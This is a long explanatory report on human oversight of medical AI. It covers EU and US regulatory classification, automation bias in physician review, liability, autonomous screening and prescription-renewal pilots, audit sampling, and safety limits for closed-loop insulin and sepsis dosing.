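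| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (class III) | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) |
| Serious | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |

The framework treats a physician's review as a partial safeguard. Software that offers a physician options falls in a lower category than software whose output leads straight to treatment, but a critical condition raises the category however the output is used. A program that lists drugs for septic shock ranks higher than one that lists drugs for hay fever, even if the two lists are equally easy to check, because a missed error would matter much more in septic shock.

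Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The classification therefore depends partly on whether a mistake is correctable, unlike the US criteria.

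Physician review also counts for less in the EU. Before selling software in class IIa or above, a company needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices against EU law. This requirement applies even if the software shows the physician the grounds for its recommendations. The program that ranks cancer drugs could be sold in the United States as non-device software, but in the EU it would be at least class IIa.

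The European Commission proposed relaxing the classification rules for certain devices in its reform package of 16 December 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. EU lawmakers were still considering the package in September 2026.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for high-risk systems. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. This covers most diagnostic software with a neural part, including most hybrids. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as another example.

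Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Developers must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

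These provisions cover several of the conditions for an adequate check, especially authority and knowledge, but are less specific about time. Article 14 requires oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so developers must work out what a physician can realistically do in an emergency. Being aware of automation bias may not help physicians much, since those in the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training.

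The more important difference from US law is that oversight does not exempt a developer from the EU's other requirements. In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation altogether if a physician is able to review its advice. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale among the additional EU requirements, and stresses that they apply on top of the device rules.

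None of these high-risk requirements applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment software, they begin on 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by its deadline does not have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using diagnostic software well after 2028 that was not designed to comply with Article 14.

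The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would tell developers in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Until those are finished, developers have little official detail on what effective oversight of a diagnosis involves.

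The July regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists the user or improves efficiency no longer counts as one. Taylor Wessing expects this to exclude some minor features of medical devices, as long as their failure would not endanger anyone.

Medical devices may yet leave this part of the Act. In the July regulation, lawmakers moved industrial machinery to its own sector's rules but kept medical devices where they were. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the disappointment of manufacturers, who had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. In September the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in its press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the pending device reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of the association's members assess devices, so they, like manufacturers,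 have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Review as a reason for less rigorous software development

Physician review can also affect how carefully a company has to build its software. IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical device software, divides software into three safety classes according to what could happen if the software failed. In the 2015 version, software is in class C if a failure could lead to death or serious injury, and in class B if it could lead only to a less serious injury. Class A is for software that can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or whose failure would not create an unacceptable risk.

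The manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, and can't justify a lower class by arguing that failure is unlikely. But it can take account of safety measures outside the software. The standard's examples are hardware, an independent software system and health care procedures.

Suppose a program calculates doses of a drug that is fatal in excess. On its own, it belongs in class C. If the hospital's procedure requires a pharmacist to calculate every dose separately before a nurse gives it, the manufacturer may be able to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and move the program to class A. The standard does not require manufacturers to document the internal architecture of class A software or verify each of its units.

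This makes sense if the outside measure is dependable. A hardware limit on how much a pump can deliver works the same way every time. A pharmacist who repeats the calculation from the patient's weight also provides a real check, though a less consistent one. A pharmacist who only compares the number on the screen with the number on the label would not notice a miscalculation.

A lower class can also increase the number of errors that reach the person checking. Let c be the share of dangerous errors that the check catches, and suppose that less rigorous development multiplies the number of errors by k. The patient is worse off than with rigorous development and no check if

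k × (1 − c) > 1

If the physician's check catches half the errors, its benefit disappears if less rigorous development doubles the error rate. If the check catches 90%, the error rate would have to rise tenfold. Manufacturers therefore need a realistic estimate of c, the share of errors caught, before relying on a care procedure. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that for physician review, c could be well below 90%. Manufacturers also depend on hospitals to keep following the procedure, and a ward that is short of staff may drop it first.

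### Does review protect patients or shift the blame?

Critics argue that physician review often protects developers and hospitals more than patients. In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter object to relying on clinicians to catch AI tools' errors, because people are bad at staying alert for occasional mistakes by a system that is usually right. If they are correct, the check becomes weaker as the software improves, because a physician who has approved 200 correct summaries has less reason to read the next one closely.

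The physician may still be responsible when something goes wrong. "Moral Crumple Zones", a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The US criteria seem to encourage this. A developer avoids device regulation by stating that it does not intend physicians to rely primarily on the software. If they do and a patient is harmed, the developer can point to that statement.

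Research on liability suggests that physicians could be blamed whichever way they decide. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) explain that US malpractice law generally protects physicians who provide standard care. Physicians take a greater legal risk if they depart from standard care on a machine's advice and the patient is injured. The legally safest course is to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, but this means disregarding good advice to do something else.

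Physicians also take a risk when they reject a machine's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge physicians in fictional cases. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the advice was to give nonstandard care, physicians were judged no more favourably for rejecting it. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. These cases were hypothetical, and real trials have lawyers, expert witnesses and lengthy evidence. Still, a physician who expects to be blamed for disagreeing with the machine is less free to refuse its advice than the rules assume.

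Defenders of review can reply that the objection applies mainly when review is the only safeguard. A physician often knows things the software doesn't, such as how ill the patient looks or what the patient wants, and someone has to be able to act on that knowledge. The large studies in ordinary care, such as MASAI and the one at Penda Health, are also encouraging. An imperfect check can be worth having if the alternative is no check, or a physician working alone.

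This reply is persuasive for tasks where the physician contributes independent information, but weaker where the physician mainly watches for rare mistakes. The readers in the eye-tracking study of mammograms had the images, long experience and full authority to disagree, and they still did worse when the software missed a cancer. The conditions for an adequate check allow physicians to catch mistakes, but a hospital can find out whether they actually do only by measuring it.

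Blame is a partly separate problem, and lawmakers can change who bears it without removing the physician. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes going further and compensating patients without establishing who was at fault, which would spare them a dispute over whether the physician or the software caused the error. But if a public fund pays for every injury, manufacturers and hospitals may have less financial reason to prevent injuries, unless the fund can recover its costs from them.

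## When may a machine diagnosis take effect without a physician's check?

An autonomous diagnosis takes effect without a physician reviewing the individual case. The argument for allowing it is stronger when the task is narrow, the machine has done well against a demanding reference standard, and its answer leads to a safe next step, such as a referral. It is stronger still if the available reviewer would add little. A physician who often overrules correct answers can make the final diagnosis less accurate than the machine's, and one who can't interpret the image has no basis for correcting the machine.

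Screening for diabetic eye disease fits this description well. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye examinations as often as recommended. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested whether staff at primary care clinics could screen patients with the system, IDx-DR, instead of an eye examination.

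A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks whether they are clear enough. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. Separate detectors then search the photographs for kinds of damage that include tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits. Another program combines the detectors' outputs and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease.

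This resembles a network-first hybrid, but the program that makes the final decision is also machine-learned, so nobody can read that decision as a written rule.

The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist, who examines them before any treatment. Patients with a negative result return for screening in a year, so only negative results go without a physician's check.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and three expert readers at a specialist center graded them by majority vote. An outside contractor held the software so that its maker, which funded the trial, could not alter it. The researchers could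 fully analyze 819 participants:

| | Disease according to the reading center | No disease, or only mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR reported no disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, IDx-DR caught 87.2% of the people with disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Most of the people it missed were not in immediate danger. It caught all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy and 47 of the 51 whose disease threatened their sight according to either the photographs or a separate retinal scan.

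The trial is good evidence, but its finding that IDx-DR caught 87.2% of people with disease is less certain than it looks. Abràmoff and colleagues compare that figure with a target of 85%, but the formal test only had to rule out a figure below 75%, and the confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. If IDx-DR had also been wrong about all 40 participants who had no completed grading from the reading center, it would have caught 80.7%. An almost identical version had caught 97% on laboratory images, so a hospital shouldn't expect laboratory results to carry over to its own clinics.

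Even the machine's worst-case figure compares well with ophthalmologists' results. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a specialist's check would not necessarily improve on the machine's diagnosis.

The maker also agrees by contract to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, an arrangement that the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This protects primary care physicians from being blamed for an image they never read. According to the same review, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system.

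EyeArt, a competitor to IDx-DR, received FDA clearance in 2020. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, it caught 95.7% of the disease that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. This result can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's, because the two studies used different definitions of disease and different reference standards. The same survey describes a randomized trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. For patients who would otherwise go unscreened, this gain in access may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

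### Chest X-rays reported as normal

ChestLink, a neural model from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes and signs the report on an adult's chest X-ray without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink received European certification for this use in 2022. The medical imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page.

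Before certification, ChestLink ran under supervision for more than a year and processed over 500,000 images, according to MedImaging. A new customer first runs it on past X-rays and compares the results with the radiologists' reports. Oxipit estimates that it can automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily chest X-ray reporting. AuntMinnie reports a much smaller share in a Danish test on 1,529 patients, where radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal and ChestLink cleared 120 of those, or 7.8% of the total.

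The share is small because developers set the threshold to avoid missing disease. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, found that systems tuned this way catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognize only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

Even a system that catches 99% of abnormal X-rays can have a noticeable error rate among the cases it clears. The Danish test included 1,100 abnormal X-rays. Such a system would wrongly clear 11 of them, alongside the 120 it cleared correctly, so about 8% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. Some of the 11 might show only trivial changes, and the error rate would be much lower in a clinic where most patients are healthy. But a hospital considering such a system needs to know how often a "normal" report is wrong, as well as how much disease the system catches.

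A report can also describe the image accurately and still mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist can learn this history from the request form and recommend the scan, but a program that analyses only the image can't.

Autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because radiation rules require a human to sign the report. Nash and colleagues think it could still help there in the short term, since an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. But they also point out that nobody has settled who would be responsible for a mistake. The instructions for radiology software usually make the professional using it responsible, which makes little sense if no professional has seen the image.

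### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a plan to withdraw physician review in stages. In its pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, so the pilot concerns treatment rather than diagnosis. The system is only loosely a hybrid. It uses generative AI to question the patient, while fixed limits determine which drugs it may renew and when it must hand the case to a physician.

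The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label, and the system checks the details against a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses, and whether the drug is working. It can't renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, sets out how review is to decrease:

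| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now leaves that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence about the blood thinners also on the list.

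Even so, 250 cases can't rule out uncommon errors. Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate of such mistakes is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 1.2%. At that rate, the next 1,000 renewals would include about 12 dangerous mistakes. Physicians would review those renewals only after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions.

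Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without review, the other 9% of these renewals would have gone to a pharmacy against a physician's judgement. Not all of them were necessarily mistakes, because reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah. The slides also describe the disagreements as generally involving mild risks. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

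The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April urging the state to suspend the pilot. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes their concern that patients could remain on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about the first phase but not about the later ones. Doctronic argues that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so it is fairer to compare the pilot with that routine than with a full consultation.

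Physicians were still reviewing every order in July, when Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to automate the process fully soon. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and it could continue after that only if the state made a new decision to extend it.

It is less clear who is responsible than it is for eye screening. A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and the office says the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. Yet the original agreement suspends disciplinary action against a physician whose only role is as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the state requires companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover.

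Utah is now applying the staged approach to diagnosis. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year pilot for mild-to-moderate acne. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. The company, Nolla Health, can apply to have physicians review prescriptions afterward only if they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. Hard stops are fixed rules that block treatment or refer the patient to a physician, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18. Doctronic's 91% would not have met the 95% threshold.

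The acne system is closer to a hybrid than Doctronic's is, because its written rules can block a treatment. However, a rule about pregnancy can't protect a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

### What goes unnoticed without a reviewer

A system built for one disease can miss others that a physician might have noticed. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma. This is a small number among 819 people, but a patient who receives a negative result may wrongly assume that their eyes are completely healthy.

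A system can also become less accurate when the patients or equipment change. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the makers of IDx-DR ran at eight clinics when they paired an updated version with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. The need to test again is easier to overlook when the change is gradual, such as when a clinic's patients become older.

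Hospitals normally discover many reading errors by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues warn that hospitals lose this method when no radiologist reads the image. They also doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause. It may take months to discover a missed cancer, and by then nobody may connect it with the software.

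### Checking a sample

Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal. In such an audit, unlike in routine review, the radiologist can read each image without knowing the AI's result, so automation bias doesn't distort the measured error rate.

Sampling works well for detecting common errors. Suppose a service handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians audit 5% of them. If a faulty update makes a fifth of the renewals wrong, the 50 cases audited in the first month should include about ten errors.

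Rare errors are much harder to find. If one renewal in 500 is dangerous, about two occur each month, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Each dangerous renewal has a one-in-twenty chance of being audited, so on average 20 will occur by the time one is audited. If physicians recognize only half of the dangerous renewals they audit, an average of 40 will occur by the time they recognize one. Auditing 10% of cases instead of 5% would halve both numbers.

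A random sample may also include very few cases from a small group of patients. If a fault affects only one rarely used drug, months could pass before anyone audits a case involving that drug. A service can reduce this problem by sampling each drug or type of patient separately, and by auditing more cases after a software update.

The auditor also needs information that the machine did not have. Suppose a patient asks to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and doesn't mention that a recent blood test showed high potassium. If the AI approves the renewal, an auditor who reads only its conversation with the patient will probably approve it too. An auditor who saw the blood test could find the mistake, but the patient might already have taken the drug for weeks. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to require access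 to patients' existing health records, and its slides for the Medical Board list better use of those records among the pilot's improvements.

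## Why is review not relied on for life-critical control, and what takes its place?

Reviewing each decision is often impossible in life-critical control, because a device may adjust a treatment hundreds of times a day or within seconds of a change in the patient. Manufacturers often automate these adjustments anyway, and argue that the device is safe because of limits on what it can deliver, testing before sale, and a fallback mode, which a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. Physicians still choose the settings, and someone has to take over when the automation stops.

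### An insulin loop, step by step

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Without it, their glucose can rise dangerously within hours, but too much insulin can make them lose consciousness. An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump, and the patient's body completes the loop. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, describe a system from the University of Virginia that repeats these steps every five minutes:

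1. The sensor measures glucose.
2. The algorithm combines the new reading with recent readings and doses to estimate the state of the body, including how much insulin is still active.
3. It predicts how glucose would respond to different sequences of doses and chooses the best sequence.
4. The pump delivers only the first dose in that sequence.
5. The body responds, and the next reading shows the result.

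This method is called model predictive control. The predictions come from explicit equations about the body, of which the main one is

dG/dt = −S_g(G − G_b) − S_iχG + d

The left side is the rate at which glucose, G, is changing. The first term on the right is its natural drift back to a baseline, G_b. The second is the effect of active insulin, χ, which depends on the person's insulin sensitivity, S_i. The last term, d, covers any remaining change, such as from a meal.

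To compare sequences of doses, the algorithm adds up a cost over the future steps:

cost = Q × (distance from planned glucose)² + κ × (shortfall below 70)² + λ × (change from usual insulin rate)²

The planned glucose level returns to a target of 120 mg/dL. The weight Q shrinks when a lot of insulin is still active, so the algorithm is more cautious after a large dose.

Suppose a woman eats a sandwich and her glucose rises from 130 to 145 in five minutes. The equations don't predict this rise from her insulin alone, so the algorithm attributes it to d and increases the dose. If the next reading shows her glucose levelling off, the algorithm reduces the dose again. A loop can correct many of its mistakes this way, whereas a diagnostic program usually receives no data on what happened to the patient. But the pump can't remove insulin, so after an excessive dose it can only stop delivering more.

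Most commercial insulin delivery systems still need the user to announce meals, according to the review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. Diabetes specialists call this a "hybrid closed loop", meaning the person and the machine share the work. "Hybrid" here does not refer to combining rules and neural models.

### Too many decisions to approve

A decision every five minutes is 288 decisions a day. A physician who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours a day for a single patient, including time in the middle of the night. The physician would also have little to judge, since each dose is small and makes sense only as part of a sequence.

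Other loops leave even less time for review. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), gives the examples of anaesthesia machines that adjust a drug according to the patient's brain activity and ventilators that adjust oxygen according to the level in the blood. A patient whose oxygen is falling can suffer brain damage within minutes. The FDA is reluctant to rely on a physician's review of urgent advice because time is short, and that reason applies even more strongly here.

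Automatic dosing can also work better than dosing by hand. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a randomized trial in which 36 adults with type 1 diabetes spent 12 days with automatic delivery and 12 days with an ordinary pump and a glucose sensor. The automatic system used model predictive control and ran without remote monitoring. Automatic delivery raised the time participants' glucose was in the target range from 61% to 69%, and cut the time it was too low from 3.5% (about 50 minutes a day) to 1.6% (about 23 minutes).

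When a device makes the decisions, the person's job becomes noticing a rare failure. If an insulin loop made one dangerous decision a year, that decision would be hidden among about 105,000 others. The device can also hide the signs that something is wrong. If a patient bleeds internally while a closed-loop pump controls their blood pressure, the pump gives more and more of the drug that raises it, so the pressure stays normal and the monitor's alarm doesn't sound. The FDA warns manufacturers about this problem and recommends showing users how much treatment the device is delivering, as well as the measurement it controls.

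### Can physicians stop an unsafe dose?

Physicians can catch many unsafe doses if they have enough time. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart, and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out.

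The researchers made up all the recommendations, so the study did not test a hybrid or any other real system. Two of the six recommendations each physician saw were unsafe, with extremely high or low doses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives a higher figure, 92%, but that includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose themselves.

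This result is better than those of most experiments on diagnosis, but the conditions were favourable. The physicians had about seven minutes per patient and no time pressure. Most of the errors were also fairly obvious. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the researchers tried out the cases on other doctors. Physicians would probably miss more errors of moderate size, and more errors of any size on a busy night.

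Even at these rates, a physician would be a poor safety device for a control loop. Suppose 1% of a machine's doses are unsafe. In every 1,000 doses, the physician would miss about two of the ten unsafe ones and stop about 287 safe ones. Some of those interruptions would be harmless, because the physician's own dose might be just as good, but a treatment with more than a quarter of its doses interrupted is no longer automatic.

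Eye tracking of half the physicians showed that they looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They may have recognized unsafe doses simply because the doses were extreme. If so, software could do part of this job more reliably. A fixed limit stops every dose above it, and a rule could block an increase in vasopressor when blood pressure is already high. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) moved in this direction by building a safety assessment of the AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends sepsis treatment, around four defined clinical hazards.

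Fixed limits, however, can't do everything a physician does. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. The model contains a neural network but is not a hybrid. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the clinicians' decisions. But this advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, when patients had abnormal results in several organ systems or when the reasonable treatments differed widely.

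The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
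| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A machine that carried out the single recommendation automatically would have made the best choice in less than a third of these cases. Physicians who saw the recommendation did far better, though their lead over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. They did not always recognize poor advice, and were about as likely to choose exactly what the model recommended when the recommendation was poor as when it was good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different dose, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. A device that let physicians only approve or reject a dose would lose the benefit of these adjustments.

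Sepsis dosing is also much harder to automate than insulin dosing. An insulin loop has an agreed target and a sensor that measures it every few minutes. As Festor and colleagues point out, nobody knows the best doses of fluid and vasopressor for an individual patient with sepsis. A dosing decision for the next hour also leaves the physician some time to think. The usefulness of a physician's approval therefore depends less on whether the patient is critically ill than on how quickly the decision must be made and whether the physician knows something the machine can't measure.

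### What the FDA recommends for closed loops

The FDA's closed-loop guidance groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change during treatment. A sensor may lose accuracy, or electrical equipment used in surgery may interfere with its signal. The algorithm may have a flaw, or the display may not show clearly what the algorithm is doing.

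The guidance lists several hazards involving users, including automation bias, complacency (monitoring a device less often or less carefully because one trusts it), losing track of the patient's condition, and losing the skills needed to take over. The first two make users less likely to notice a failure, and the last two make them less able to respond.

One of the main safeguards is a limit on what a device can deliver. The FDA gives the example of an anaesthesia device that must never supply gas with less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air. Manufacturers can also limit how quickly a dose changes and how much the device delivers over time, counting any drug the body hasn't yet responded to.

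The Virginia insulin controller shows why one limit may not be enough. Its published equations keep the pump's rate between zero and one unit a minute, and let the planned rate change by at most 0.05 units a minute from one five-minute step to the next. These limits apply even if the glucose predictions are wrong, but they are loose. A rate that started at zero and rose as fast as they allow would deliver almost 20 units in the first hour, enough to endanger many adults who hadn't eaten. The algorithm normally avoids this by penalizing low glucose when it plans the rate, but that protection depends on the predictions. A limit on total active insulin would protect the patient more directly.

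The FDA also recommends a fallback mode, which can keep the device running. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a pump might continue at a preset rate and sound an alarm. The user then needs to know why the pump switched modes, how much drug the patient has received, and how the patient's vital signs have changed. Manufacturers should consider how long a person takes to react, because a fallback mode that needs a response within ten seconds is little use if the nurse is in another room.

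Simulation lets developers test far more situations than they could try on patients. In virtual testing, a computer simulates both the device and the body. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the actual device to a simulated patient, which can reveal problems such as a pump that responds too slowly. Developers generally use a simple model of the body to design the algorithm and a more detailed one to test it. If they used the same model for both, the tests could miss an error in the model because the algorithm would have been designed with the same error.

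If the instructions for a closed-loop device rely on a user to recognize a dangerous situation and intervene, the FDA's guidance recommends that the manufacturer submit test results showing that this safeguard works. This is stricter than the agency's approach to decision support, where it makes no specific recommendation about such evidence, although neither guidance is binding.

It also recommends training in which users may experience failed alarms, rare emergencies and their own complacency. Practising failures seems more useful than being warned about them, but manufacturers should still test whether the training works.

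The FDA says less about neural models. Its guidance explicitly makes no specific recommendations on the machine-learning aspects of a closed loop, and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. It does recommend that they describe the model, how the developers trained it, and whether the data represent the intended patients. Written rules need scrutiny too. For instance, if a clinical study tested a dosing table with hourly changes, a device that applies the table more often may not be as safe.

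The FDA does not appear to have replaced this guidance. It has proposed broader guidance on device software that uses AI. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the comment period closed in April 2025 and that a final version might not appear until late 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, below its main list.

### A neural network that copies a controller

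The University of Virginia has tested a neural network in this role. Model predictive control solves an optimization problem in every cycle, which is demanding for the small chip in an insulin pump. The researchers therefore trained a network to give the same doses as the original controller with much less computing. This hybrid uses explicit knowledge, the controller's equations and limits, only during training.

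To create the training data, Castillo and colleagues ran the original controller on 100 simulated patients for a total of 4.5 million days, with varying meals, exercise and insulin sensitivity. This produced about 1.3 billion examples, each pairing a patient's state with the controller's dose. Most showed ordinary situations, so a network trained on all of them could become very accurate in common states but less accurate in rare ones. That would be a serious flaw in a medical device, since dangerous states are often rare.

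The researchers therefore removed near-duplicates. For two examples with states xᵢ and xⱼ and doses uᵢ and uⱼ, they calculated the distance

J = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀS_x(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)ᵀS_u(uᵢ − uⱼ)

where S_x and S_u set how much differences in state and dose count. They kept a new example only if its distance from every example already in the set was above a threshold. The second term keeps two similar states if the controller gives them very different doses, as it might when glucose is close to a dangerous level. At one threshold, including this term nearly doubled the number of examples, from 11.7 million to 21.8 million. But it cut the largest dose difference between a state and its closest match in the set by 98%. Overall, selecting the examples made the trained network about four times as accurate.

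The tests measured how closely the network copied the controller in simulated situations, so they can't show that the controller's doses are right or that real patients behave like the simulated ones. The original controller can't choose a dose outside its limits, but a network that copies it only learns to stay within them and could exceed them in an unfamiliar state. Developers can restore the guarantee with a final step that moves any forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that combines a separate safety component with model predictive control and a neural model that learns by trial and error.

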